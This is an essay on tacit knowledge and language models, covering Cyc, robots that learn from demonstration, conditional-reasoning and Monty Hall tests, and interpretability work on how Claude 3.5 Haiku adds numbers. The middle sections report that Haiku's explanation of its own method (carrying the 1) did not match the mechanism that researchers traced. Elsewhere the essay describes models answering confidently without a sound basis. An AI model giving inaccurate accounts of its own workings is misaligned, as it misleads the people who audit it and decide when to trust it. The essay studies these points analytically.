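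Cyc is weaker evidence than Denning suggests. He thinks it confirmed that much of what makes people experts cannot be stated. But Lenat's staff were mainly collecting what everybody knows, and they stated tens of millions of pieces of it. Slow reasoning and a poor understanding of English also held Cyc back, so its failure does not show that unstatable knowledge was the cause. Denning gets better support from Lenat and Marcus, who concede that English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Computers now recognise cats very well, having learned from pictures.

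### Polanyi's paradox and Polanyi's revenge

The economist David Autor gave the difficulty its best-known name in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He used Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell to explain which work computers had taken over. Programmers could write out the steps of bookkeeping and repetitive factory work, and so automate them, but not the steps of persuading a client or cleaning a hotel room. Employment therefore grew among well-paid professionals and poorly paid manual workers, and shrank in between.

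This explains what happened when programming meant writing out steps. A system that learns from examples doesn't need the steps written out. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. It had learned to judge positions from records of games and from playing itself. Strong players make such judgements constantly but can only partly explain them. AlphaGo's weights encode a way to judge positions that nobody wrote down.

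The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, writing in Communications of the ACM, thinks developers have drawn the wrong lesson from these successes. Early AI handled tasks for which people had explicit knowledge, and later systems learned tasks, such as recognising faces, for which people had only tacit knowledge. Now, he complains, developers insist on having systems learn from data even where explicit knowledge is available. He calls this Polanyi's revenge. One group trained a network on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, whose rules are simple. A commercial system for detecting melanoma could mistake a harmless mole for cancer because a surgeon had drawn on the skin next to it. Any dermatologist could have explained that the ink was irrelevant to the diagnosis, but there was no way to give the system such advice.

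Kambhampati's complaint is nearly the reverse of Denning's. He sees machines that have plenty of tacit knowledge but cannot use what people are ready to tell them. His argument is stronger than Denning's for the systems he describes, since a network that has learned to assess moles from images contains almost none of its knowledge in a form its makers stated. Part of his complaint does not apply to the language models that came later, because a user can write the advice about ink into the context window.

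Lenat and Marcus also worry that text leaves out the most obvious facts. Hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe, because everybody knows it. When Lenat and Marcus asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, it answered incorrectly. They proposed that Cyc generate millions of such obvious statements for language models to train on. Later models answer questions of this kind without that help. As with grammar, they can learn what text leaves unstated, here from everything people write about cats, breathing and what adults know.

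### Mown lawns and pizza: a test of context

Denning's third premise also needs a further step. Even if every context rests on an earlier one without end, that would stop a machine only if the machine, unlike a person, had to trace the whole chain. People answer a question about dinner without doing so, using a finite brain and a few decades of experience.

In a 2022 essay, Denning and Arquilla make a more practical version of this argument. They write that a network cannot adapt to a new situation because its internal rules stay fixed once training ends, and retraining takes too long. But adding a sentence to a language model's context window can immediately change its answer without retraining. How well the model adapts then depends on how well it uses that sentence.

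Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with sentences containing "if". Suppose Mary has said that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50, and Paul has not mown it. Did he get the money? Most people say no. Suppose instead that Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, and John is not hungry. Is there pizza? Here many people say yes, because John's appetite does not affect the oven. In classical logic the two sentences have the same form. "If p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so when p is false, q may be either. People add something from context:

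- Logic alone: ¬p ∨ q (either p is false or q is true)
- The lawn, as people usually hear it: p ↔ q (the money comes if he mows, and only then)
- The pizza, as many people hear it: q (there is pizza in any case)

The researchers put such questions to 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. When the "if" part was true, the literal meaning was enough to answer the question, and people and models did about equally well. When it was false, people gave the expected answer more than 88 per cent of the time for sentences like the lawn one and 57 per cent of the time for those like the pizza one. The models did much worse overall, and most fell into two groups. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed strict logic, which allows no conclusion about the money or the pizza. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer in 11 per cent of the lawn cases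 and 3 per cent of the pizza cases. Another eight treated every "if" as "only if". One of these, Llama 3.3, scored 97 per cent on the lawn cases and 17 per cent on the pizza cases.

Morosi and colleagues call this a decontextualization bias, a preference for the literal or formal reading over what the speaker evidently means. They think it arises because models do not learn language in real situations, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Accuracy did not differ reliably with a model's broad type of architecture, with training aimed at reasoning, or with whether its developer had released it openly.

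The scoring is also somewhat harsh on the models. The question was what is true "based on what Mary says", and a careful reader might fairly reply that her words do not determine the answer, but the researchers counted that reply as a failure. By the same standard, people failed in 43 per cent of the pizza cases.

Still, people often changed their reading to suit the sentence, and the models rarely did. Missing context cannot explain this difference, because the prompt contained the few facts that mattered. The cause also doesn't seem to be a limit of text alone or of one architecture, because models of the same broad design settled on opposite readings. That points to details of training, and Morosi and colleagues say their findings do not mean that such reasoning is inherently unattainable. They ran the tests in October and November 2025, and developers have since replaced the leading models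 on their list.

Denning warns that machines that cannot read unstated context may be impossible to align reliably with what people want. The study supports a narrower concern that a model may follow a request literally when the person plainly meant something else.

### Robots that learn from demonstration and practice

The violinist is Denning's example of a skill that people cannot communicate to machines. For simpler physical skills, engineers have found a way that needs no description. A person steers a robot's arms by remote control through a task, such as folding a shirt, and does so many times. A computer records what the cameras see and how the arms move. Developers then train a network to produce the person's movement, a, from the camera images, o, and a written instruction, l. Training reduces the error

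−log p(a | o, l),

the same measure that developers use when they train a language model to predict the next token. The person steering the robot uses tacit skill throughout and never has to explain it.

Google DeepMind built RT-2, which it presented in 2023, by taking a model that had learned from images and text on the web and training it further on demonstrations that 13 robots had gathered over 17 months in an office kitchen. The company wrote each movement as a short string of whole numbers representing the change in the arm's position and rotation and the opening of the gripper, so the model could output a movement as it would output a word. When told to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2 picked up a toy dinosaur. In trials with objects, backgrounds and surroundings that were absent from the robot data, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for its predecessor.

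RT-2 had learned from web data which toy was the dinosaur, but its developers reported that it learned no new movements from that data. Its physical skills stayed within the range of the demonstrations. This supports part of the first objection to language models. Models do seem limited in how much of this kind of skill they can learn from text, even with pictures added, though training on recordings of movement overcame that limit.

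In 2025, researchers extended the method to harder tasks. Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics on thousands of hours of demonstrations with two-armed robots. For six especially difficult tasks, including folding an origami fox and packing a lunch box, the developers added between 2,000 and 5,000 demonstrations of each. The robots then succeeded 79 per cent of the time on average, and they packed the lunch box, which takes more than two minutes, in every trial. The company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes that were not in the training data, where it put away dishes and tidied bedrooms. When the training data covered about a hundred homes, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home.

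A robot that only copies people has little experience of its own mistakes. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence added practice. Its robots attempted a task, and people took over to correct them when they went wrong and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Physical Intelligence used these marks to train a second network to estimate how far the robot was from finishing. Training could then favour movements that brought the robot closer to finishing than expected. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number the robot completed in an hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Practice can also reveal details that the demonstrator never noticed, as trial and error did for the inventors of the TEA laser.

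These robots are far below a virtuoso's level, and thousands of demonstrations for one task are far more than a person needs. Demonstrating by remote control may also lose part of the skill, because cameras and joint positions record little of the pressure that a violinist feels through the bow, though engineers can add touch sensors. The results refute the general claim that people cannot pass performance skills on to machines, but they don't show how much skill this method can pass on.

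### What the violinist feels

Denning replies that even if a robot could watch and imitate skilled people, it has no biological body, so it cannot grasp how the musician feels when playing beautiful music or how the audience feels when hearing it. An essay in Communications of the ACM makes a similar point about language, that people care about truth and sincerity and that machines "do not and cannot care".

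The reply changes the subject from skill to experience. A violinist's skill is her ability to produce certain sounds in changing conditions, which listeners can judge without seeing her, while her experience is what playing is like for her. A robot might have the skill and feel nothing, just as a chess program can win without enjoying it.

Feeling and skill could be connected. Perhaps a violinist plays a phrase well partly because it moves her, and shapes the next one by sensing that the hall has gone quiet. If a machine without feelings cannot find a substitute for this, listeners will be able to hear that it plays worse, and its lack of feeling will have limited its skill. If they hear no difference, the feeling was not necessary for the performance, however much it matters to the violinist. Either way, Denning cannot infer the limit on skill from the absence of feeling alone. Similarly,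 a model that does not care about truth may still give accurate answers, and people can check whether it does.

Success rates cannot show whether a machine could feel anything. Denning says robots cannot feel because they lack a biological body, which assumes that feeling requires one.

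## How a language model adds two numbers and how it says it does

Researchers have now read some of the tacit knowledge inside a machine for one simple skill, although Denning writes that people cannot read such knowledge. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The researchers also asked the model how it had done the sum, and its answer described a different method.

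Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95.

This method needs no carrying. Numbers that end in the same digit are at least 10 apart, so if the rough estimate is off by less than 5, the last digit determines the answer. Here the nearest numbers ending in 5 are 85, which is 7 away from 92, and 95, which is 3 away, so the answer is 95.

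When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each ability. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually give the schoolbook method, but it learned to add by predicting the right answers, with no method specified. Haiku had also given its answer in one word before the researchers asked for an explanation, so it had no written steps to rely on.

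### How the researchers traced the sum

Haiku processes text in layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then many artificial neurons process the information at each token. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a result. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, describes a method for dealing with this problem.

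The researchers first trained a second network to imitate the neurons. Its units, called features, are much more numerous, up to 30 million for Haiku, but training pushes them to be active only rarely. If y is the output of the neurons in a layer and ŷ is the imitation, training reduces

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λS,

where the sum runs over the layers, S grows as more features become active, and λ sets how heavily that counts. In the largest version, only about 235 features were active at a typical token. Many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it. For addition they could do better, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot exactly when each feature was active.

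They then put the features in place of the neurons and worked out which feature drives which. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A = a × w,

where a is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection between them. The input to t is the sum of all such influences. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes those that hardly affect the answer, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

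A trace made in this way describes the imitation, which might reach the same answer by a different route from Haiku's. So the researchers tested Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, which was still roughly the right size but had the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path.

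At the centre of the last-digit path are features that work like entries in an addition table. One of them responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs such entries. Suppose a single feature had to recognise every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. Its total input f is a part that depends on the first number plus a part that depends on the second, so

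f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

The feature is active when f is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A network therefore needs an intermediate step between reading the two numbers and representing their sum.

Haiku also uses the entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic exercises. The entry was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6, lasted about 39 minutes and so ended at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

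### How much the traces leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say their traces gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They say that even in these examples, the traces capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The imitation is one source of loss. For Haiku, its error was 21.7 per cent on a normalised scale. For a smaller research model, the features alone produced the same next token as the model half the time, on prompts where the model was right but not very confident. To trace a prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the imitation match the model exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. In one representative trace of the small model, features supplied 80 per cent of the input to the important parts, but only 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced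 all the way back to the prompt.

The method also takes attention as given, so it records what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered three dates. Haiku chose (B), 1945. The trace showed a feature that responds to text following "(b)" but not how the model had recognised the right date.

A later paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, found a bias in this method by testing the same kind of imitation on a toy network whose workings were known. The imitation could match the network's behaviour while replacing a long chain of steps with several short parallel chains, which hid how the network produced that behaviour. The pressure to keep few features active encouraged this replacement. The mechanism reported for addition also consists of two short parallel paths,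 so that finding needs support from other methods.

The interventions changed Haiku itself, not only the imitation. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier studied neurons directly in other models and found what they called a "bag of heuristics", in which some neurons respond to rough size and others to remainders such as the last digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for separate digit positions across a wide range of models, but it disputes the word "heuristics" and describes the process as structured and compositional.

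Researchers agree less about the addition table. In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describe attempts to repeat the tracing work on small open models. The attempts reproduced many of the original findings, but the organisations warn that the method can "shatter" smooth structures into separate pieces. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers along a helix, like points on a spiral staircase, where the height gives the size and the position around the turn gives a remainder. In their account, the model adds by trigonometry. The table entries may be how this smooth process appears after the tracing method has split it into pieces. According to the report, a trace also shows only how a model computes one particular sum, not how it adds in general.

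Better tools may ease some of these worries. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the model's original neurons instead of an imitation, using an improved way to score each neuron's influence. About 200 neurons accounted almost completely for how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They also repeated another of Anthropic's cases, in which a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first works out that the state is Texas. The table and the helix are rival descriptions of the details of addition, but both have the model handle size and remainders separately, and neither includes a step that carries the one.

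### Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge

Haiku adds by a method that it does not describe. Whether this counts as tacit knowledge depends on the definition. Polanyi and Collins based their definitions on what people cannot say. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies, with neural networks in mind, proposed a definition based on what causes behaviour. Budding (2025) applies Davies's definition to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*

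Davies wanted something between two extremes. A system like Cyc knows a rule explicitly, because the rule is written down inside it and the program looks it up. At the other extreme, a system merely conforms to a rule if its answers fit, whatever produces them. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may conform both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils while using only one of them. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule, in Davies's sense, if the rule is not written down in it but corresponds to a structure that brings about the behaviour. He set three conditions:

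- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- Causal systematicity: where a group of inputs and outputs shares a pattern, one component of the system is at work in all of them.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs in such a group share a property that engages that component.

Budding illustrates the second condition with a network that answers "Paris" to various questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. The network meets the condition if one component is involved in all those answers, but not if it has memorised the answer to each question separately. The answers are the same in both cases, so only interfering with the network can distinguish them. Changing a shared component alters every answer in the group, while changing one memorised answer alters only that one.

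Davies himself denied that networks of the usual kind could have tacit knowledge, because he thought they failed the third condition. Such a network represents a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern varies with context, so "coffee" has a different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". If nothing is common to all the inputs about coffee, nothing can direct them all to the same component.

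Budding replies that the inputs need not share an identical property. Language models convert words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to send similar inputs through the same processing. As evidence, she cites a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also gave the new location when they rephrased the question, and most unrelated facts stayed as they were. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Hase and colleagues later found that editing other parts of a model worked about as well as editing the part where the fact seemed to be stored. A successful edit therefore does not show where the model stores a fact.

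The addition case meets the first condition easily, since "36", "59" and "95" stand for numbers.

The addition example offers better evidence on the second condition than the Eiffel Tower example does. Haiku has a table entry for the pattern that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5. The pattern covers 200 of the 10,000 sums that the researchers ran, and Haiku uses the same entry for the astronomical table and the journal citation. When the researchers swapped the entry, the last digit of the citation's year changed as predicted. But the condition holds only for this pattern and others like it. The traces contain no component that carries the one, so they provide no evidence that Haiku tacitly knows the schoolbook method.

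This case suggests that Budding concedes too much on the third condition. Closeness in general would not help with last digits, because 36 is close to 37 in size but must be grouped with 46 and 86 here. One particular feature, "ends in 6", sends 36 to the right table entry, and other numbers ending in 6 share it. That is nearly the common property Davies asked for, though it is a component of a pattern spread over many neurons and not a separate symbol. The main doubt is whether the features belong to Haiku or to the imitation. On the helix account, too, numbers with the same last digit share a position in the part of the representation that tracks remainders after division by ten.

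So by Davies's definition, Haiku has tacit knowledge of how last digits combine. It also has explicit knowledge of the schoolbook method, at least in the sense that it can state the method. But when it adds 36 and 59 in one step, it merely conforms to that method.

Some philosophers would object that this is not knowledge, because knowledge involves beliefs and concepts, which a structure in a network may lack. Budding sets that dispute aside, since her argument concerns only what causes the model's behaviour. She also distinguishes two kinds of tacit knowledge: the kind an observer needs special tools to find, and the kind nobody could describe even in principle. Haiku's addition is tacit only in the first, weaker sense, because the researchers have described a good part of it.

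### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Critics who raise the first objection say that language models hold only what people can put into words. Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues almost the opposite, that the abilities worth having are those that nobody can write down as rules. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

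1. Suppose that people could explain a language model completely.
2. Then some set of rules that people can read would describe what the model does on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a program of if-then rules that engineers write after interviewing experts.
4. But expert systems are weaker than language models, as forty years of experience have shown.
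5. So no such set of rules can cover everything the model does, and the supposition is false.

Cheng concludes that whatever language models can do beyond expert systems is exactly what rules cannot capture.

The fourth step is the weakest. Experience covers only the expert systems that people managed to build. A set of rules that described a language model on every input would do everything the model does, so it would be a far stronger expert system than any of those. The history shows only that interviewing experts does not produce such rules, so they may still exist.

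In one sense, a model's weights and the instructions for multiplying and adding them are plainly a finite set of rules that a computer follows step by step. People cannot take these rules in because there are billions of weights. That would make quantity the obstacle, but Cheng insists that it is not.

Cheng's correction of Polanyi is that skilled people cannot say what they know because the conditions are continuously coupled, meaning that each depends on the others from moment to moment. The usual reading, according to Cheng, is that there are too many conditions to list. If that were the only difficulty, better recording and faster computers would eventually overcome it. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he has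 pushed, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. If-then rules divide the world into separate cases, so Cheng holds that no number of them could capture such a skill.

Cheng is right that a list of separate cases describes butchery poorly, but rules can also be equations, which routinely express how continuous quantities depend on one another. Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle is one example. Computers handle coupled quantities in steps that only need to be small enough for the job, and language models themselves run on digital computers in this way. Cheng also concedes that a thick enough manual could "in theory" describe the butcher's skill and that writing it is impossible only in practice, which makes the obstacle the quantity of description again.

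Cheng argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a model could not explain itself, but the theorem limits what a formal theory can prove, not whether a system can contain a description of itself. Programmers have long written programs that print their own complete code. Cheng also objects that if a larger system explained the model, something would have to explain the larger system. That would matter only if people had to take the larger system's explanation on trust, but they could test it by intervening on the model, as the researchers did to test their trace of the sum.

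The addition case gives Cheng some support. Researchers traced how Haiku adds two small numbers, which rule-based programs have always been able to do. They have not traced the more impressive step of recognising that a citation calls for addition, which Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work. Cheng also cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. This is a good reason to expect any explanation short enough to understand to be incomplete. But the theorem does not show which inputs an explanation gets wrong, and they may not be the ones that show the model's most valuable abilities.

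### A valid explanation that is false of the model

The addition case refutes the simplest form of the first objection, that a language model holds only explicit knowledge. Haiku adds by a method it does not state, so it has some tacit knowledge. It resembles a native speaker who, when asked about grammar, repeats a rule from school that has little to do with how she forms sentences. But the case is not evidence about the harder kinds of tacit knowledge, somatic and collective, because adding last digits doesn't require a body and sums are the same in every society. Critics can still argue that models lack these kinds.

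The case bears on the third objection because an explanation can justify an answer without describing how the model reached it. Anyone can check Haiku's explanation, and it is a good reason to believe that 36 and 59 make 95. It is a false account of what the model did, which doesn't matter to someone who needs only this answer but may mislead someone who wants to know whether to trust the model with the next sum. The explanation describes the schoolbook method, which works for numbers of any length. The method in the trace works only while the rough estimate is off by less than 5, which is easy for two-digit numbers and much harder for sums in the millions, so the explanation gives a wrong idea of where the model is likely to fail.

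With people, the ability to explain something is fairly good evidence of understanding it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this inference is unsafe for language models, because many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel and the one that produces an explanation may not be the one that does the task. They propose basing trust on whether a sound mechanism reliably controls the output. This standard is sensible, but an auditor must look inside the model to apply it, and tracing gave useful results for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried.

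The false explanation seems to come from present training, since developers had trained Haiku to give plausible explanations but had not trained it to report on its own activity. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training can teach models to describe their internal workings accurately, and whether a model can describe itself better than another model can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that studies of this kind did find that models describe themselves better. It argues that this advantage may not be introspection, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model first has to learn to translate them. An auditor can use an accurate report whether or not it comes from introspection, but needs a way to check it, which the traces provide for small sums.

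## A fringe physics paper and a changed puzzle: knowledge held by a community

Collins has studied collective tacit knowledge, the kind that belongs to a group, among physicists who try to detect gravitational waves. These waves are faint ripples in space from events such as the collision of two black holes. The physicists' main instrument, the interferometer, splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two long arms and compares them when they return. Physicists in the field take for granted that the light should travel through a vacuum. In a 2014 study, which Collins and Thorne describe in their paper on language models, Collins sent a small group of these physicists an article whose author argued that detectors of this kind could not pick up the waves. He asked whether they would follow it up.

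They chose not to, although the author was a physics professor at a university and the article looked competent. "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," one of them remarked. From their answers and his own knowledge of the field, Collins put together eight reasons:

1. Their training had turned their attention elsewhere.
2. Something about the style was wrong, in ways that are hard to spell out.
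3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or a similar one by him.
6. He had achieved little in science.
7. The journal and the article relied on a small circle of authors who cited one another.
8. It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and physicists no longer spend time on those.

The first reason is Collins's own, from his studies of how scientists learn what to read. The physicists supplied the other seven.

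Collins and Thorne think that almost all of this judgement is tacit. Citations among a journal's authors can be counted, but nobody could say how many are too many, and Collins and Thorne joke that their own paper, which cites Collins many times, might fail the test. Physicists also sometimes take strange claims seriously, and one in the study said he knew "about the risk in missing an unknown Einstein". When Joe Weber, a respected pioneer of the field, claimed that his detectors were orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed, his colleagues considered the idea.

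Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgements during their apprenticeship, mostly by talking with other experts in small groups that outsiders cannot join. New ideas also start in these conversations, and most are abandoned there. Little is published until the group has begun to agree, and a language model has access only to what is published. The model might still reach the same verdict as the physicists, because mainstream authors rarely write about interferometers without a vacuum. But Collins and Thorne object that a statistical preference for common ideas would exclude every radical innovation along with the crank ones.

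The list gives their argument less support than they suggest. The physicists could state seven of the eight reasons when asked, and a model with a search tool could look up the author's record, the journal's standing and who cites whom. The physicists did not state how much each reason should count or when to make an exception for someone like Weber. Collins and Thorne do not report showing the article to a language model, so their study does not show whether a model would have taken it seriously. The physicists lost nothing by ignoring the article, since detectors with evacuated arms recorded their first gravitational wave in September 2015.

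### Glass doors and goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne did test models on a puzzle named after Monty Hall, the host of an American game show. A car is behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to change to B. Most people think it makes no difference, but changing doubles the chance of winning the car. If the car is behind B, the host has to open C. If it is behind A, he can open either of the others and picks C half the time. So

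P(car behind B | host opens C) = (⅓ × 1) / (⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × ½) = ⅔.

In 2023 Colin Fraser described on Medium what he called the Dumb Monty Hall problem. He told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. A contestant could then see the car and would need no probabilities, but ChatGPT still recommended switching to B. About a year later, language models gave the right answer. Collins then tried his own version, in which the doors were opaque but the goats had defecated on their way in, and ChatGPT got that right too.

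For a new test, Collins and Thorne changed what the prizes were worth. In their version, the handful of people left alive by an apocalypse agree to play Monty Hall's game, again for one car and two goats. The contestant picks box A, the host reveals a goat in C, and the contestant may now change. Is it wise to do so? If c is the value of the car and g the value of a goat, changing is better than staying by

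(⅔c + ⅓g) − (⅓c + ⅔g) = (c − g) / 3.

This is positive only if the car is worth more than the goat. Where there is no petrol and little food, the car may well be worth less.

In the last week of April 2025, they asked 20 models the question, and all 20 advised the contestant to switch to B. Thirteen did not mention the apocalypse. Claude did, but only to add that "the math remains the same". The researchers also explained the original puzzle and its solution to some people and asked them the same question. Of the 14 replies, they set aside two that gave no reasons and two that argued about the original solution. The remaining ten people all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Six would stay with A, although two of them wrongly thought that the two closed boxes had equal odds. One wanted the open box, which certainly held a goat. The other three said the answer depended on which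 prize the contestant wanted.

The contrast is striking, but the comparison gave people a slight advantage. They had just heard the original puzzle explained, so they had reason to ask why the new version included an apocalypse, while the models were given only the question. One of the discarded human replies was just "yes", which is what the models advised. The 20 models were also not all independent, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Google's Gemini. And a contestant who agrees to play "the Monty Hall game" has perhaps agreed to play for the car. Even so, none of the models mentioned the goat, as a helpful adviser would have done.

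No model replied that it depends on what the contestant wants, either. Collins and Thorne, with Rob Evans and Paul Newbury, attribute language models' fluent but unfounded answers to a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not there is a reliable basis for doing so. They argue that people acquire a "classroom sensibility" as children, which helps them judge when evidence is sufficient and when to admit that they do not know. Their paper, summarised in *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), a statement from Thorne's university, Cardiff Met, describes 13 problems of language models. Three are failures of reflexivity, such as not assessing one's own expertise before making a claim, four arise in dealings with people, and six are simple technical mistakes.

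The response imperative is a fair description of how many models behave, but the proposed cause, the lack of a childhood, is harder to accept. A model that developers trained to admit ignorance would not have had a childhood either. If such training works, the lack of a childhood was not what prevented models from admitting ignorance.

### Did the written record improve, or the reasoning?

Why did models fail the glass-door puzzle in 2023 and pass it later? Collins and Thorne think that the models did not learn to reason better. People had discussed Fraser's puzzle on the internet, and either the models learned from the discussion or somebody at the company corrected them by hand. In their picture, knowledge begins as talk, then appears in scattered and conflicting writing, and finally becomes a settled body of text. A model does well on settled questions and seems to get cleverer as more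 questions become settled. (Too much text on the familiar version of a question can also mislead it, a problem they call overshadowing.)

They predict from this that once people have read about the apocalypse puzzle and discussed it, models will handle it within a year or two. They also predict that this improvement will not help with the next new puzzle, because each one starts with nothing written about it.

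The first prediction, that later models will solve the puzzle, cannot decide between the two explanations, because anyone who thinks that models are learning to reason expects the same result. A better test would use puzzles that are kept private and given to each new generation of models. Collins's version with the dirty goats comes close to such a test, because probably no one had written about it. ChatGPT solved it, and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Perhaps it had learned from the discussion of glass doors that any clue to the car's whereabouts matters, and recognised a new clue. But applying a lesson from one case to a different one is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

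Another of their tests could separate the explanations more sharply. In April 2025 they asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and all answered no. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had just announced a large research effort into the causes of autism that would include vaccines. Collins and Thorne plan to keep asking the question. If many poor studies changed the models' answers while the good evidence stayed the same, that would strongly suggest that the models follow the written record instead of weighing it.

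Their paper makes the modest claim that some sudden improvements on particular kinds of puzzle come from new text or from corrections by developers. They accept that a model's architecture, size and training can improve it too. They also make the bold claim that models seem to get cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer", and that they fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question.

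Training by reward is the main difficulty for the bold claim, because a model that learns from scores assigned by a program can improve even if nobody writes anything new. It is hard to say how much recent progress comes from this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model's abilities to text prediction, training by reward and alignment together, and reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of small games whose rules the player has to discover.

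More direct evidence comes from results that no earlier text contained. The algorithms that refuted SETH in October 2026 were new, and so was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude a month later. Human writing supplied the concepts and the earlier theorems, as it does for human mathematicians, but not the answers. The bold claim is therefore false as a general statement about new questions.

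### Closed domains and frontier science

Collins had already addressed results like the Riemann proof before it appeared. In September 2026, he wrote in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that computers can make discoveries in a "closed space", where somebody has already cleaned the data or fixed the rules, including discoveries that people lack the speed and endurance to make. He counts chess, Go, mathematical problems and protein folding among these spaces. He calls molecular biology "hypernormal" science, meaning that its practitioners no longer disagree about what exists and how it behaves, leaving a very large number of puzzles to solve.

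Collins uses BACON, a program from the 1980s, to show how other science differs. BACON received data that already fitted Kepler's laws of planetary motion, though its admirers said it had rediscovered them. Kepler had to work out which observations to trust and what pattern to look for when nobody had agreed on either. Scientists settle such matters within a community, and Collins thinks intelligence is found there. No individual controls how the English language changes, and he says people take on the knowledge of the groups they join as a thermometer takes on the temperature of its surroundings. He had already argued in 2024 that human intelligence is a "property of societies, not individuals". Asked whether anyone can build a machine that mimics it, he answers "Not yet", which again stops short of claiming an inherent limit.

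The distinction preserves Collins's view of science, but he has to give up the bold claim, because a question can be entirely new and still belong to a closed domain. The distinction could also become circular. Collins and Thorne write that any domain in which computers contribute new knowledge "must be" close to hypernormal, and if success is enough to make a domain closed, no success could count against their view. To avoid this, they would have to classify a domain before anyone knows how well computers will do in it. Collins's criterion for this is whether experts still disagree about what counts as a result. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. By Collins's criterion, these belong to frontier science only if physicists had not yet agreed on what a solution would look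 like, and physicists seldom call something an open problem before they agree on that.

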